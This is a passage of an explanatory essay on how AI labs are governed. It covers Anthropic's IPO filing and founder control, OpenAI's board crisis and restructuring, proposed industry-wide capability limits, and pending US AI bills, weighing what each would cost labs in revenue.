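The prospectus commits directors to balancing shareholders' returns against the mission, which allows them to give up revenue but sets no minimum amount they must give up. Mowshowitz's reading is that Anthropic makes no promise to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

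This leaves critics little they can enforce. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) found that the filing gave the company "wiggle room". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that the mission "needs machinery" (Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target.

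Anthropic says in its filing, quoted by KSL, that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their majority lets them ignore a bad quarter, so they could pass Sharma's test if they chose to. Withholding Mythos in April would have been harder if impatient shareholders could have replaced the board.

But the founders have their own reasons to want revenue. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $29 billion at the early December price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with almost $6 billion. The pledge weakens the personal motive, though someone who plans to fund charities still has a reason to want more money. The founders also want Anthropic to lead the industry, partly because they think a careful leader can influence the others. A founder who believes that might release a model early to stay ahead, even without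 caring about money.

Giving away shares doesn't reduce the founders' votes. Lichtenberg calculates that they could keep control after giving away 98% of their stock. They would then have less to gain from a risky release, but also less to lose from an accident that ruined the company.

### OpenAI's foundation

In November 2023, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. It didn't answer to investors and had no duty to make a profit. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

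After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but the company would have been worth little without its staff.

Fortune writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason for Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, but an independent review blamed a breakdown of trust, so the dismissal is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. If Anthropic's trustees tried to remove Dario Amodei, employees could still follow him to a competitor, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do with Altman.

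In October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints all of the business's directors and can dismiss them at any time.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to agree to the change, and they obtained a stricter rule than Anthropic's. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can also stop a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. State officials can act if the company breaks these terms, so enforcement doesn't depend on investors.

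The rule has weaknesses. A director can argue that releasing a model quickly serves the mission because it keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful labs. When the restructuring closed, the foundation and the business had almost the same board members. The foundation also held shares worth about $130 billion, so it had a large financial interest in the company it was supposed to restrain.

The restructuring also ended the cap that limited the returns of OpenAI's first investors to 100 times their investment. The cap had given them less reason to gamble on an enormous return. It would have had little effect on whether to spend another month on testing, since OpenAI was still losing money and was far from reaching the cap.

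### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind has no board of its own that could put safety before Alphabet's revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for more independence, but the talks ended without a deal. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. In 2025, Brin told staff to stop building "nanny products".

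Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Either could postpone a model for a year and keep his job, but either could also overrule his safety staff. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its chief executive has to keep the support of the board and the large funds that own its shares.

xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but dropped that status in 2024, CNBC reported the following year. Few people noticed at the time. Anthropic would find this harder, since the trust chooses most of its board, but a company's legal purpose lasts only as long as the people with the votes want to keep it.

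### Why labs propose common limits

Even a founder who can't be dismissed can lose customers. If Anthropic released nothing new for a year while its rivals carried on, its revenue for that year would fall from $68 billion to about $29 billion, assuming, as before, that the market isn't growing. If every leading lab paused, its revenue would fall only to about $53 billion under the same model, because customers could leave only for open-weight models. A joint pause would therefore cost Anthropic about $15 billion in sales, compared with $39 billion if it paused alone.

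On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

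The revenue at risk would depend on where labs set the limits. A limit above anything they expected to build soon would cost them nothing. A limit that delayed all of OpenAI's future profits by a year would reduce their present value by 13%, if investors want a 15% annual return. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, that comes to about $160 billion. Labs could keep selling existing models.

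A limit also needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Labs already calculate perplexity during training, so reporting it would take little extra work.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and offered to work with other labs. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which could make a model much better at programming or hacking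 while keeping it within the limit.

This objection is serious because many of the most valuable recent improvements have come from reinforcement learning. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep training until labs find a better measure. Kaplan gave up some secrecy by publishing the figures, but his reply didn't put any of Anthropic's sales at risk.

Neither proposal would bind a lab that refused to join. No court or regulator would enforce a voluntary agreement, so the labs would have to monitor each other and decide how to respond if one broke it. They could also face action under competition law, because regulators may treat an agreement among rivals to hold back products as a cartel, whatever its purpose.

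### What a law could add

A law could bind labs that would never sign an agreement. It could also protect a lab that wanted to be careful by making its competitors bear similar costs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, so the main difference for a lab's revenue is how often the government could intervene.

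| Proposal | What it would add | Revenue at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Sales of any model the government blocks |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Sales of every advanced model while it waits for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside labs, liability for models' unintended actions against others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Delayed sales, plus compensation to victims |

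Schiff's bill would change the cost of testing most directly. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a lab $1.1 billion in sales. If the government took a month to approve every advanced model, a lab couldn't avoid that delay by cutting its tests short, and its American competitors couldn't use the month to overtake it. A small lab might suffer more than a large one, though, because it has fewer other products to sell while it waits.

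Liability would change the lab's own calculations. In the same example, an accident would cost society $1 trillion but the lab only $50 billion, so the lab would wait a month only if that cut the chance of an accident by at least 2.3 percentage points. If a court could make the lab pay $264 billion, as much as Anthropic has in cash and credit, the threshold would fall to about 0.4 points, still well above the 0.11 points that would justify the wait for society. The change would barely affect a lab with little money.

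The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Altman and Brockman proposed, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The government, rather than the labs, would decide whether a safeguard was adequate. The government would still need a measure that labs couldn't game, so Kaplan's objection also applies to a law.

A separate, much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would cover models already on sale. If so, it would threaten the labs' existing revenue as well as their growth, and they might be unable to pay for the compute they have ordered.

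American law can't easily stop a foreign lab from publishing a model's weights. In the joint-pause calculation, all the lost customers went to open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. The United States could ban American businesses from using those models, but customers elsewhere could still switch. American labs would therefore lose some sales under any strict limit that China didn't share.

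Congress also moves more slowly than the labs. Its current term ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, in mid-2028 at the earliest. Labs release new models every few months, so they could release several generations before the rules applied.
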